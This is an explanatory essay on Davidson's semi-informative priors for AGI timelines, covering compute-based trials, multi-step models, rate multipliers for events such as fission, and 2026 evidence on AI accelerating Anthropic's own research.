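In five years, developers completed almost as many trials as the cautious scenario allowed for sixteen years, and they moved faster than the aggressive scenario's average pace. The figure of 746 is probably too low for the end of 2026, since later models may have used more computation than Grok 4. If the computation used in the largest run has kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach about 6 × 10^27 operations by then. That would bring the total to about 990, close to what the middle scenario allowed by 2036.

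This growth has raised the yearly rate, since the years from 1956 to 2020 averaged only 64 trials each. But the new trials have failed, which lowers the estimated chance per trial. With Davidson's central inputs, the 746 trials count as 35 ordinary years and had a 6.7% chance of producing AGI. The trials up to July 2025 therefore account for nearly all of the 7% that he gave the cautious scenario. Their failure was 93% likely, so it is weak evidence and lowers the estimated chance per trial by only about 7%.

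Training Grok 4 also used about 500 times as much computation as the 30-year brain figure, so that figure has failed as a firm prediction. The result changes Davidson's version much less, because he spreads the probability over so many orders of magnitude that going 500 times past the even-odds point raises the cumulative probability only from 50% to about 53%.

### When growth slows

The yearly rate peaks when computing grows fastest in percentage terms, which may be long before training runs reach their greatest size. If training runs grow fivefold in one year, that growth counts as 162 trials. If they then double in the next year, the second year adds more operations than the first but counts as only 70 trials.

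The table below shows the effect for a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting five doublings of computing power as one doubling of researcher-years. It starts from a training run the size of Grok 4's and assumes that AGI has not arrived.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Trials per year | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance over ten years at that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (trend since 2020) | 162 | 1.4% | 12.6% |
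| 3.3 times | 119 | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| 2.5 times | 92 | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| 1.6 times | 47 | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| No growth | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Ten years at the top rate would multiply the largest run by almost ten million, which nobody should expect. The middle rows correspond to trends in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its findings up to November 2026. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario for the near future of AI, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow at a similar rate of 2.25 times a year until December 2027.

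Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers can run them for longer or give them a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of AI computing in 2025, so their share can still rise, though not past 100%. Unless chip production speeds up, the growth of training runs must eventually fall to about 2.5 times a year, which would reduce the yearly rate by over 40%.

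Training runs also cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018, and warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. If nothing replaced that third, growth of five times a year would fall to 2.9 times. Developers could use more chips at once to compensate, but that takes money and construction time.

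Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) discusses those two constraints. Scaling up by several more orders of magnitude would cost hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, so investors are likely to proceed in stages, checking the revenue from each project before they commit more. Bigger projects also take longer to finish, which lengthens each stage. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a more severe slowdown, with the computing power used for training growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Repeating the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. This forecast corresponds to the table's row for 1.6 times, where the yearly chance is not far above the 0.27% calculated from calendar years for 2027.

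Funding had not run short by late 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, to over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's grew faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how fast spending on training is growing, but they weaken the argument that disappointing returns will soon hold investors back. Chip supply and construction times are a stronger reason to expect growth in computing to slow.

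An older projection shows how much the date of the slowdown matters. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip supply could support a run of about 9 × 10^29 operations by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The central figure is larger than the run that Davidson's aggressive scenario reaches in 2036. If developers manage it, training runs will have grown more in ten years than they do in 16 years of that scenario, and the years after 2030 may contain few trials. A forecast for 2036 would then depend mostly on what happens before 2030.

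Growth can also stall for a year or two and then resume. Posts collected under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* predict that no data centre will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. (A war or an export ban could cut supply overnight, but a forecaster would treat that as a separate event.)

A slowdown in hiring would lower the rate more gradually. In a field that has long grown by 11% a year, all past work amounts to about 9.6 years of work at the present size. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, the yearly number of trials would halve after about ten years and keep falling, because each year's work would be a smaller share of the total. Davidson considers an extreme case in which the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays the same. The chance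 that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is then 41%, compared with about 0.02% if he counts calendar years. A forecaster who finds 41% absurd has a reason to give some weight to the calendar-year version.

### Computing power as a proxy for progress

The obvious objection to computing trials is that larger training runs are only one source of progress towards AGI. Researchers also find better algorithms, training data and ways to use finished models, but none of this counts as a trial unless someone also breaks the record for computing. Taken literally, the rule means AGI has no chance of arriving in a year without a record run, however much researchers discover.

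The efficiency gains are too large to ignore. The 44-fold improvement in image recognition required no increase in computing. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. These figures concern the use of finished models, but here too a count of operations misses much of the improvement.

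Davidson concedes part of this. He would have preferred to count all the computing that goes into AI research, but chose the largest run because it is easier to measure and forecast. The exchange rate between computing and research also makes a large difference. If one doubling of computing is worth as much as one doubling of researcher-years, the cautious scenario gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036. If ten doublings of computing are worth one doubling of researcher-years, the chance is 4.4%. In the aggressive scenario, the chances are 22% and 8.1%. One study of image recognition is weak evidence for any particular exchange rate in that range.

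A trial that combines research effort and computing power would be better, and he suggests one for future work. A year without a record run would then still count if research continued, so a forecaster would not treat a pause in data-centre construction as a pause in progress.

Computing growth can overstate progress too. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected it to grow by only 50% by 2030, far more slowly than training runs. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time as the money. If developers use additional computing on repeated or poor data, a 1% increase may bring less progress than it did in 2020. The chance per trial would then be falling, although the method assumes it is constant.

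Effort and progress also influence each other. Investors put more money into AI when its results impress them, and Davidson notes that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier spending has paid off. The growth in spending since 2020 therefore does more than fund extra trials. It is also some evidence that AGI is closer, which his method doesn't take into account.

These errors point in different directions, so computing trials are more useful for correcting the calendar estimate than as a forecast on their own. Davidson weights the three types of trial equally. After lowering his computing estimate to 13% to allow for fewer virtual successes, he gets an average of about 8% for AGI by 2036. The right weights depend on how the forecaster arrived at 1/300. Someone who chose that number already expecting AI research and computing to grow quickly would count that growth twice by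 adding the other two types of trial, and should stay closer to the calendar estimate.

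## What changes if AGI needs several steps

The yearly chance of AGI might have risen since 1956 because research or computing grew, and also because some of the work has to come before the rest. If AGI needed three inventions, each building on the one before, nobody was going to produce it in 1957. Davidson finds it intuitive that AGI was more likely to be created in 1970 than in 1957. His basic model implies the opposite, because its predicted rate is highest in the first year and falls with every failure. Splitting the project into steps removes this oddity, even if each step has a constant rate.

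### A small example

Suppose a project takes 100 years on average. If it has one step with a constant rate, it has a 1% chance of finishing each year.

Now split the project into two steps of 50 years each on average, where work on the second cannot begin until the first is complete. Each step has a constant rate of 2% a year. The project can finish in the next short period only if a single step remains, so

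rate of the project = 2% × the chance that only one step remains

At the start, the chance that only one step remains is zero. If r is the rate of each step, the chance that neither step is complete by time t is exp(−r × t), and the chance that exactly one is complete is r × t × exp(−r × t). So if the project is unfinished at time t, the chance that only one step remains is r × t/(1 + r × t). With r at 2% a year, this chance is 0.2/1.2, or 17%, after ten years, and the project's rate is 0.33% a year. After 50 years the chance is 50% and the rate is 1% a year, the same as for the single-step project. The rate then keeps rising towards 2%.

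The table adds a project with three steps of 33⅓ years each.

| Years without success | Yearly rate, one step | Yearly rate, two steps | Yearly rate, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.33% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.93% |
| 70 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

All three projects take 100 years on average, but their chances of finishing early are very different. The chance of finishing within the first ten years is 9.5% with one step, 1.8% with two and 0.4% with three. After 70 years without success, the chance of finishing in the next ten is 9.5%, 11.3% and 12.3%. Someone who knows only that the project is unfinished after 70 years would therefore lose little accuracy by using the single-step model.

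The early figures follow a general rule. Suppose there are n steps with rates r₁ to rₙ, and the time elapsed is short compared with the average length of any step. The chance that all n events happen by time t is then roughly r₁ × … × rₙ × tⁿ, and they come in the right order in one case out of n!, so

P(finished by t) ≈ r₁ × … × rₙ × tⁿ/n!

rate at t ≈ r₁ × … × rₙ × tⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

This is the "hard steps" result, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in the 1980s in an argument about the evolution of intelligent life. The early rate grows as a power of time, and the power depends only on the number of steps, not on how hard each one is. (A Weibull curve with k = n has the same early shape.) When the elapsed time doubles, the rate doubles for a project with two hard steps, quadruples for one with three, and grows 512-fold for one with ten. While the steps remain hard in this sense,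 the chance of success in the next year rises with each year of failure, whereas under Laplace's rule it falls.

### Davidson's two extensions

In the example, the rate of each step is known, but Davidson treats the difficulty of each part as uncertain, as he did for AGI as a whole. In his first extension, AGI arrives once researchers have completed several independent parts, in any order. He points out that many definitions of AGI are lists of tasks or abilities, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting, or reaching human-level vision, language, planning and social skills. A part could also be a breakthrough that AGI requires, such as good memory or the ability to learn from few examples.

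Every part has the same first-trial probability, 1/M, with one virtual success and a start date of 1956. The chance that researchers complete a given part within n years is n/(M + n − 1). Because the parts are independent, the chance that they complete all k of them is

P(AGI within n years) = (n/(M + n − 1))^k

He then chooses M so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays where it was in the single-part model. For N = 300 that chance is 25%. It requires M to be about 100 with two parts, 60 with three and 17 with ten. With a hundred parts, M has to be about 2.4, so that each part has better than a 40% chance of falling in its first year. More parts therefore mean easier parts. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. Each column starts from a different first-trial probability in the single-part model:

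| Number of parts | Starting from 1/1000 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| A hundred | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

Requiring more parts raises the estimate because the total probability over 100 years is fixed, so if the extra parts make AGI less likely in the early decades, they must make it more likely later. With two parts and N = 300, the chance of AGI in the first year is about one in 10,000 instead of one in 300. The yearly chance overtakes that of the single-part model after about 33 years and peaks at 0.34% after about 71. It then declines, because long failure suggests that at least one part is very hard. At the end of 2026, the chance of AGI within ten years is 2.6% with one part, 3.4% with two and 4.5% with a hundred.

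Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on the period over which the forecaster holds the total chance of AGI fixed. Davidson uses 100 years because he had periods of 50 and 100 years in mind when he chose the first-trial probability. If he had held the 500-year chance fixed instead, the 4.2% would have fallen to 4.0% with two parts and 2.9% with a hundred. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, a hundred parts would have cut his 2036 estimate from 1.5% to 0.1%. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in this argument for a very low estimate, because some ambitious fields have succeeded quickly, but he gives it some weight by raising the probability that AGI is impossible.

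Holding any total fixed also assumes that the forecaster has already accounted for the separate steps. Davidson did this, since the possible need for several breakthroughs was one of his reasons for going as low as 1/300. But a forecaster who chose 1/300 assuming a single breakthrough, and now believes that AGI needs two of that difficulty, should lower the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 1.4%.

His other extension requires researchers to complete the steps in order, at most one per trial. This has no convenient formula, so he ran simulations. With the 100-year chance fixed again, the changes go in the same direction as for independent parts but are larger. With ten steps, the yearly chance is lower than in the simple model for about 50 years, then overtakes it, and from then on the two differ by at most a factor of about two.

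That agreement would disappear if the steps were expected to take much longer than the time elapsed. If AGI needed two steps in sequence, each known to take 1,000 years on average, the yearly chance of finishing after 70 years would be 0.0065%, nearly eight times lower than for a single step averaging 2,000 years. Davidson rejects such sequences for AGI because, he argues, nobody in 1956 could reasonably have insisted that it needed so many steps that it could not arrive by 2020. The simulations cannot confirm this judgement about how hard AGI looked at the outset.

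### Whether the trials have to be real

In the comments on Epoch AI's guide, readers debated whether a constant chance per trial makes sense for an invention. One argued that the earliest attempts at any specific invention had essentially no chance, and that success became nearly inevitable once the prerequisites were in place. Another countered that Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament, and that carbonized cotton would have worked just as well if he had tried it earlier. The first commenter replied that Edison's search came at the end of a much longer effort. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric bulb in hundreds of years of trying, Humphry Davy and others made short-lived electric lights early in the nineteenth century, and the first patent came about 40 years before Edison's bulb.

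The two descriptions are compatible. Edison was working on one step, and it is fair to say that each material he tried had roughly the same chance of working. That model fits the whole history of electric light poorly, because his step could not begin until others had finished theirs. AGI research since 1956 looks more like that whole history, so the critic is right that the years are not identical trials. This does not settle whether treating them as identical leads to bad estimates.

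Davidson grants that a realistic model would have many stages and would give the first trials a lower chance of success. He offers three replies. The first is to start the count later, for instance in 1966 if AGI had no chance in the first ten years. He admits that this isn't fully satisfactory, since the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping in 1966. The second is to use the models with several parts or steps. The third is a direct defense of the simple model, in Appendix 12 of the report. He also returns to the objection in his reply to two of the report's academic reviewers, Hájek and Strasser.

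The appendix drops the trials altogether. What remains is a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take, whether one measures effort in years, research or computing. With one virtual success, the probability in 1956 that AGI would arrive in year n was

P(n) = (N − 1)/((N + n − 2) × (N + n − 1))

For N = 300, this curve starts at 1/300 and falls to about a quarter of that height by its median. Someone can accept it as a fair summary of how long AGI might take without believing that the chance of AGI was the same in 1957 and 2026. An objection to the trials therefore matters only if it leads to a curve that gives a noticeably different chance for the years in question.

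Davidson thinks that any reasonable curve would move the 2036 estimate by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard AGI looked at first, how much to learn from failure, and how fast research and computing will grow. As one check, he tries a curve that doesn't fall at all, which raises the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 5.3% at a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9% to 16% at 1/100. No version of his curve can rise with time, but the models with several parts can, and with the 100-year chance fixed they too stay within a factor of two. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, concludes that the inputs, rather than the mathematical form, drive the results.

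Davidson admits that the argument isn't watertight, and one of his own examples shows where it fails. Suppose someone is certain that AGI needs more than 10^20 computing operations and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, his curve has to give AGI a 57% chance by 10^23 operations in order to reach 90% by 10^40, because so much of its probability lies in a long tail. Spreading the 90% evenly over the twenty tenfold increases gives only 13.5% by 10^23, so the choice of distribution changes the answer by a factor of four. Davidson recommends the even spread whenever a forecaster has a definite end-point, so his defence applies only to forecasters without one.

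### Knowing how many steps remain

The models with several steps give estimates close to the simple model's mainly because Davidson updates only on the fact that AGI has not arrived. He makes no assumption about how many steps were complete by 2020. After several decades, only one step may well remain, and this possibility accounts for nearly all the chance of reaching AGI in the near future.

In the two-part model with N = 300, there is a 58% chance that exactly one part remains at the end of 2026, and a 42% chance that both do. AGI has a 5.6% chance of arriving within ten years if one part remains, and a 0.3% chance if both do. The 3.4% estimate is the weighted average of these two figures. The hundred-part model's estimate depends even more on not knowing how many parts remain. In that model, each part is so easy that only about two of the hundred are unfinished on average. Learning that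 one part remained would raise the ten-year chance from 4.5% to 12%, and learning that three remained would lower it to 0.2%.

Davidson makes a similar calculation in another appendix. He gives each remaining part a first-trial probability of one half, as Laplace's rule would, and assumes that researchers have failed at all of them for 64 years:

| Parts known to remain in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
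|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Evidence that three parts of the problem remain unsolved lowers the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 to below 1%, even under wildly optimistic assumptions about each part. The estimate for 2120 falls much less, because a century leaves time to solve even hard parts.

But these low numbers depend on the parts being independent. In this model, a forecaster who has watched researchers solve 997 parts out of a thousand learns nothing about the last three, and still gives a 0.8% chance that all three will be solved. That is hard to believe, because a field that solves 997 problems has usually found methods that help with the rest. A single discovery might also solve all three at once, which would bring the chance back towards 20%. Davidson calls the independence assumption fairly unrealistic, though he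 adds that it needs to hold only approximately, and for only two of the parts. A forecaster who argues that AGI is far off because several abilities are missing therefore has to show that those abilities need separate solutions.

Davidson's method ignores current AI research, which provides evidence about what remains to be done. He suggests a simple way to include some of this evidence, by counting any years it rules out as failures in advance. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks that too much work remains for AGI to arrive before 2030. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 2.6% to 7/379, or 1.8%. This adjustment is crude because the annual chance jumps from zero in 2030 when it should rise gradually. It also can only lower the probability, so it can't account for evidence that a single step remains.

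The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions clearly in the abstract and introduction, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. Davidson mentions in his introduction that he assumes nothing about completed parts, but he leaves out this condition in his executive summary when he reports that the results survive the change to several parts or steps. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think the simple model is more robust than it is.

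Another academic reviewer thought the order of breakthroughs deserved much more attention than it got. If AGI takes three breakthroughs in sequence, a forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. Suppose the last step has a first-trial probability of 1/100. If researchers have been failing at it for the 70 years since 1956, it has a 5.6% chance of being achieved in the next ten years. If an earlier breakthrough has only just made work on it possible, no failures count against it and the chance is 9.2%. Under a single constant rate, all 70 years count equally, whichever step people were working on.

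The same reviewer considered Davidson's figure about as reasonable as any other single estimate, but would not have bet money on it and objected to using a single number at all. One number cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin of unknown bias. The reviewer preferred to keep several weighted probability distributions and choose the action that limits the worst regret across them. Davidson replied with an example in which research on AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while skipping the research is worth 1 in either case. If only one of five equally weighted models says that AGI is near, the research has an expected value of 0.6, less than the 1 from skipping it. But the greatest possible regret is 1 from doing the research and 2 from skipping it, so a person who wants to limit regret does the research. For a forecaster who can't tell whether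 one part remains or two, 3.4% is a sound estimate of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Someone deciding how to prepare would also want to know that this figure averages 5.6% for one remaining part and 0.3% for two.

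## Adjusting for events that raise the rate

A forecaster should raise the estimate after learning that researchers have completed one of the steps towards AGI, or after seeing a powerful new method or a rush of investment. An inciting event is a dated occurrence of this kind, after which the rate is higher. Its rate multiplier is the factor by which the rate increases.

To adjust for such an event, a forecaster first defines it precisely enough that two people would agree on when it happened, such as "an AI system trains its successor without human help" rather than "better AI". The forecaster then estimates the event's chance per year and its rate multiplier, calculates the chance of AGI with and without the event, and averages the two, weighted by the event's probability.

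### The formula

Let h be the rate of AGI before the event, a the yearly rate at which the event itself happens, and k the rate multiplier, so that the rate of AGI afterwards is kh. There are two ways for T years to pass without AGI. In the first, neither AGI nor the event happens, which has probability exp(−(a + h)T). In the second, the event happens at some time s, and AGI then fails to arrive in the remaining T − s years despite the higher rate. For a short interval ds around s, the probability of this is

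a × exp(−(a + h)s) × exp(−kh(T − s)) ds

Adding this up over every s from 0 to T, and including the first case, gives

P(no AGI within T years) = exp(−(a + h)T) + a/(a + h − kh) × [exp(−khT) − exp(−(a + h)T)]

(If a + h happens to equal kh, the fraction divides by zero, and the whole expression becomes exp(−(a + h)T) × (1 + aT).)

Davidson's 1/300 and 70 failures give a rate h of 0.27% a year for 2027. If an event with a 10% yearly rate would multiply h by ten, the first term over ten years is exp(−1.027), or 0.358. The fraction is 1.321 and the bracket is 0.763 − 0.358, so the second term is 0.535. The chance of no AGI is therefore 0.893, and the chance of AGI within the ten years is 10.7%, compared with 2.7% without the adjustment.

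A rougher calculation gives nearly the same answer. The event has a 63% chance of happening within the ten years, and when it does, it comes after 4.2 years on average. That leaves 5.8 years at the higher rate, for a 15.5% chance of AGI. Weighting that by 63%, and the 2.7% chance of AGI without the event by 37%, gives 10.8%.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier:

| Rate multiplier | Chance of AGI in ten years, event at 10% a year | Chance of AGI in ten years, event already happened |
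|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 23.7% |
| 30 | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 46.8% | 93.3% |

No multiplier can raise the middle column above 64%, because there is a 36% chance that the decade passes with neither AGI nor the event. The event's own rate matters less than the multiplier. Halving that rate to 5% a year lowers the 10.7% figure to 7.3%, and doubling it to 20% raises the figure to 14.9%.

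These figures treat 0.27% as a known rate, but it is an average over rates that might be true. A year without AGI makes the higher of those rates less likely, and the effect is stronger in years when the rate is multiplied by ten. Allowing for this lowers the 10.7% to about 9.9%, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about k.

### Causes and evidence

The formula applies only to events that raise the true rate. Other events don't change it but show that it was higher than people thought, or that the goal is nearer.

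The earlier forecaster, who considered two possible rates, 2% and 0.2% a year, predicted a rate of about 0.6% after 70 years of failure. Suppose an AI system now passes a test that it would be five times as likely to pass if the true rate were 2%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate rises from 22% to 58%, and the predicted rate roughly doubles, to 1.25%. The result changes the forecaster's estimate without making AGI easier to build. However many such tests the system passes, the predicted rate cannot exceed 2%, but an event that makes AGI easier to build can raise the true rate above that.

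If a new method has just raised the rate, earlier failures are only weak evidence about the rate from then on. But if a test result suggests that the rate was high all along, the 70 earlier failures still count in full as evidence against that idea.

Forecasters are most likely to go wrong with evidence that has not yet arrived. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a demonstration in the next year that would multiply the predicted rate by ten, today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by probability. The 10% chance of a tenfold rate already accounts for all of today's estimate, so a year without the demonstration would have to bring the estimate down to zero. A forecaster who applies the formula for causes to future evidence is raising the estimate merely because they expect that evidence to be favorable.

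### Counting breakthroughs twice

Davidson based his rate of 1/300 largely on projects that took decades, and breakthroughs, wars and booms happened during those projects too. His list includes the atomic bomb, for example, so the discovery of fission already shortens his average wait. A forecaster who starts from this rate and then raises it for an ordinary breakthrough counts the effect of such breakthroughs twice.

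The error can be large. Suppose the rate averages 0.27% a year over a century of effort, including the effect of events, so the chance of AGI within the century is 23.7%. Suppose also that the typical event in the record has a 10% chance of happening each year and multiplies the rate by ten. To give the same 23.7%, the rate must be about 0.03% a year before the event and about 0.30% after it. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is then 1.3%, which is below the unadjusted 2.7% and far below 10.7%. Once the event has happened, the ten-year chance is 2.9%, barely above the unadjusted figure, because most of the century was likely to come after the event.

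So a breakthrough of the usual size, at the usual time, does not justify moving far from the base rate, but an unusually large one does. In the same example, an event that multiplied the early rate by a hundred instead of ten would raise the ten-year chance to 26%. An unusually early event also justifies some adjustment, because the higher rate then applies for more years than the average accounts for.

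### Fission and the bomb

Nuclear fission is the standard example of a discovery that brought a distant technology close. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realized from this that the uranium nucleus had split.

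Physicists raised their estimates at different times. By Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi gave a chain reaction in uranium about a 10% chance in early 1939. Experiments that March showed that fission releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Niels Bohr still doubted that anyone could separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram. The true figure was far higher, but their estimate made the project look practical. In 1941 a British committee expected material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945.

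The discovery of fission was partly a cause, since it raised the real chance of a bomb each year by giving physicists a process to work on. The neutron experiments were evidence, since uranium had always released those neutrons and physicists only learned of it from the experiments. Frisch and Peierls's calculation was evidence at first, then became a cause when it helped persuade governments to fund the work.

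The bomb came six years and seven months after the discovery. One success in that time suggests a rate of about 15% a year, which is 45 times Davidson's 1/300. But a single wait measures the rate very poorly. The 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 56% a year, so the multiplier could be anything from about 1 to 170.

The effect attributed to fission in that estimate also includes the effects of everything that happened afterwards, including a world war and some $2 billion of American spending. German and Soviet physicists learned of fission at about the same time as their American counterparts, but Germany never built a bomb, and the Soviet Union didn't test its first until August 1949. The multiplier therefore reflects the combined effect of the discovery and the effort that followed.

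People also remember fission because a bomb followed. The first large fusion explosion, in 1952, made fusion power look close to many people, but decades of work have not produced a commercial power station. A forecaster who estimates multipliers from famous successes will set them too high.

### The AI booms after 2012 and after ChatGPT

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and money and researchers moved into deep learning, the method behind it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Davidson counted 59 doublings between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. At 4.5 times a year, about 22 of them fall between 2010 and 2020, which leaves 37 for the previous 54 years. The pace rose from about 0.7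 doublings a year to 2.2. If the chance of AGI follows percentage growth in computing, the rate multiplier for the deep-learning boom was about three.

The growth estimate starts two years before AlexNet, so the contest may have drawn attention to a boom that had already begun. This shows why the date assigned to an event matters.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is far better known, but by the same measure its multiplier was close to one. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, hardly faster than before, and enormous investment may have been needed just to maintain the old growth rate. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, but a multiplier can't be calculated from this without a matching figure for the years before 2022.

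In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fits several curves to four measures of AI capability and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

A forecaster who already counts trials by computing power has included both booms and should not multiply the rate for them again.

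### AI that automates AI research

The main current candidate for an inciting event is AI that speeds up AI research. If it works, it would cause the rate to rise, because faster research means more chances of AGI per year. The effect might also compound, with each system helping to build the next one sooner.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index" of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and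 Claude investigated how staff did them and rated how automated they were. An independent rater might have given lower ratings.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, all the work together would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Going from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore doesn't imply a rate multiplier anywhere near 26.

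Anthropic's own public statements about speed were more modest, and the three described here did not claim a sustained doubling. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. Its public report in August described the speed-up as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a private version of that report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

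A newer and more independent estimate is higher. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

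This was more than some informed outsiders had expected. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had judged that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The doubling is still uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. AGI could come from any of those companies, so 1.4 may be the more relevant figure. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR concedes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also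 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. But companies also use computing power to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this increase reduces AI's share to below half.

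He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If effective labour and computing power both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is a little under half the increase from doubling both. The split matters more for future progress, because AI can multiply labour without multiplying chips, than for the present rate, which is higher whichever input is responsible. A forecaster who has already counted the growth in computing should multiply the rate only by what AI adds.

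Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one: the progress in algorithms from extra research effort, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

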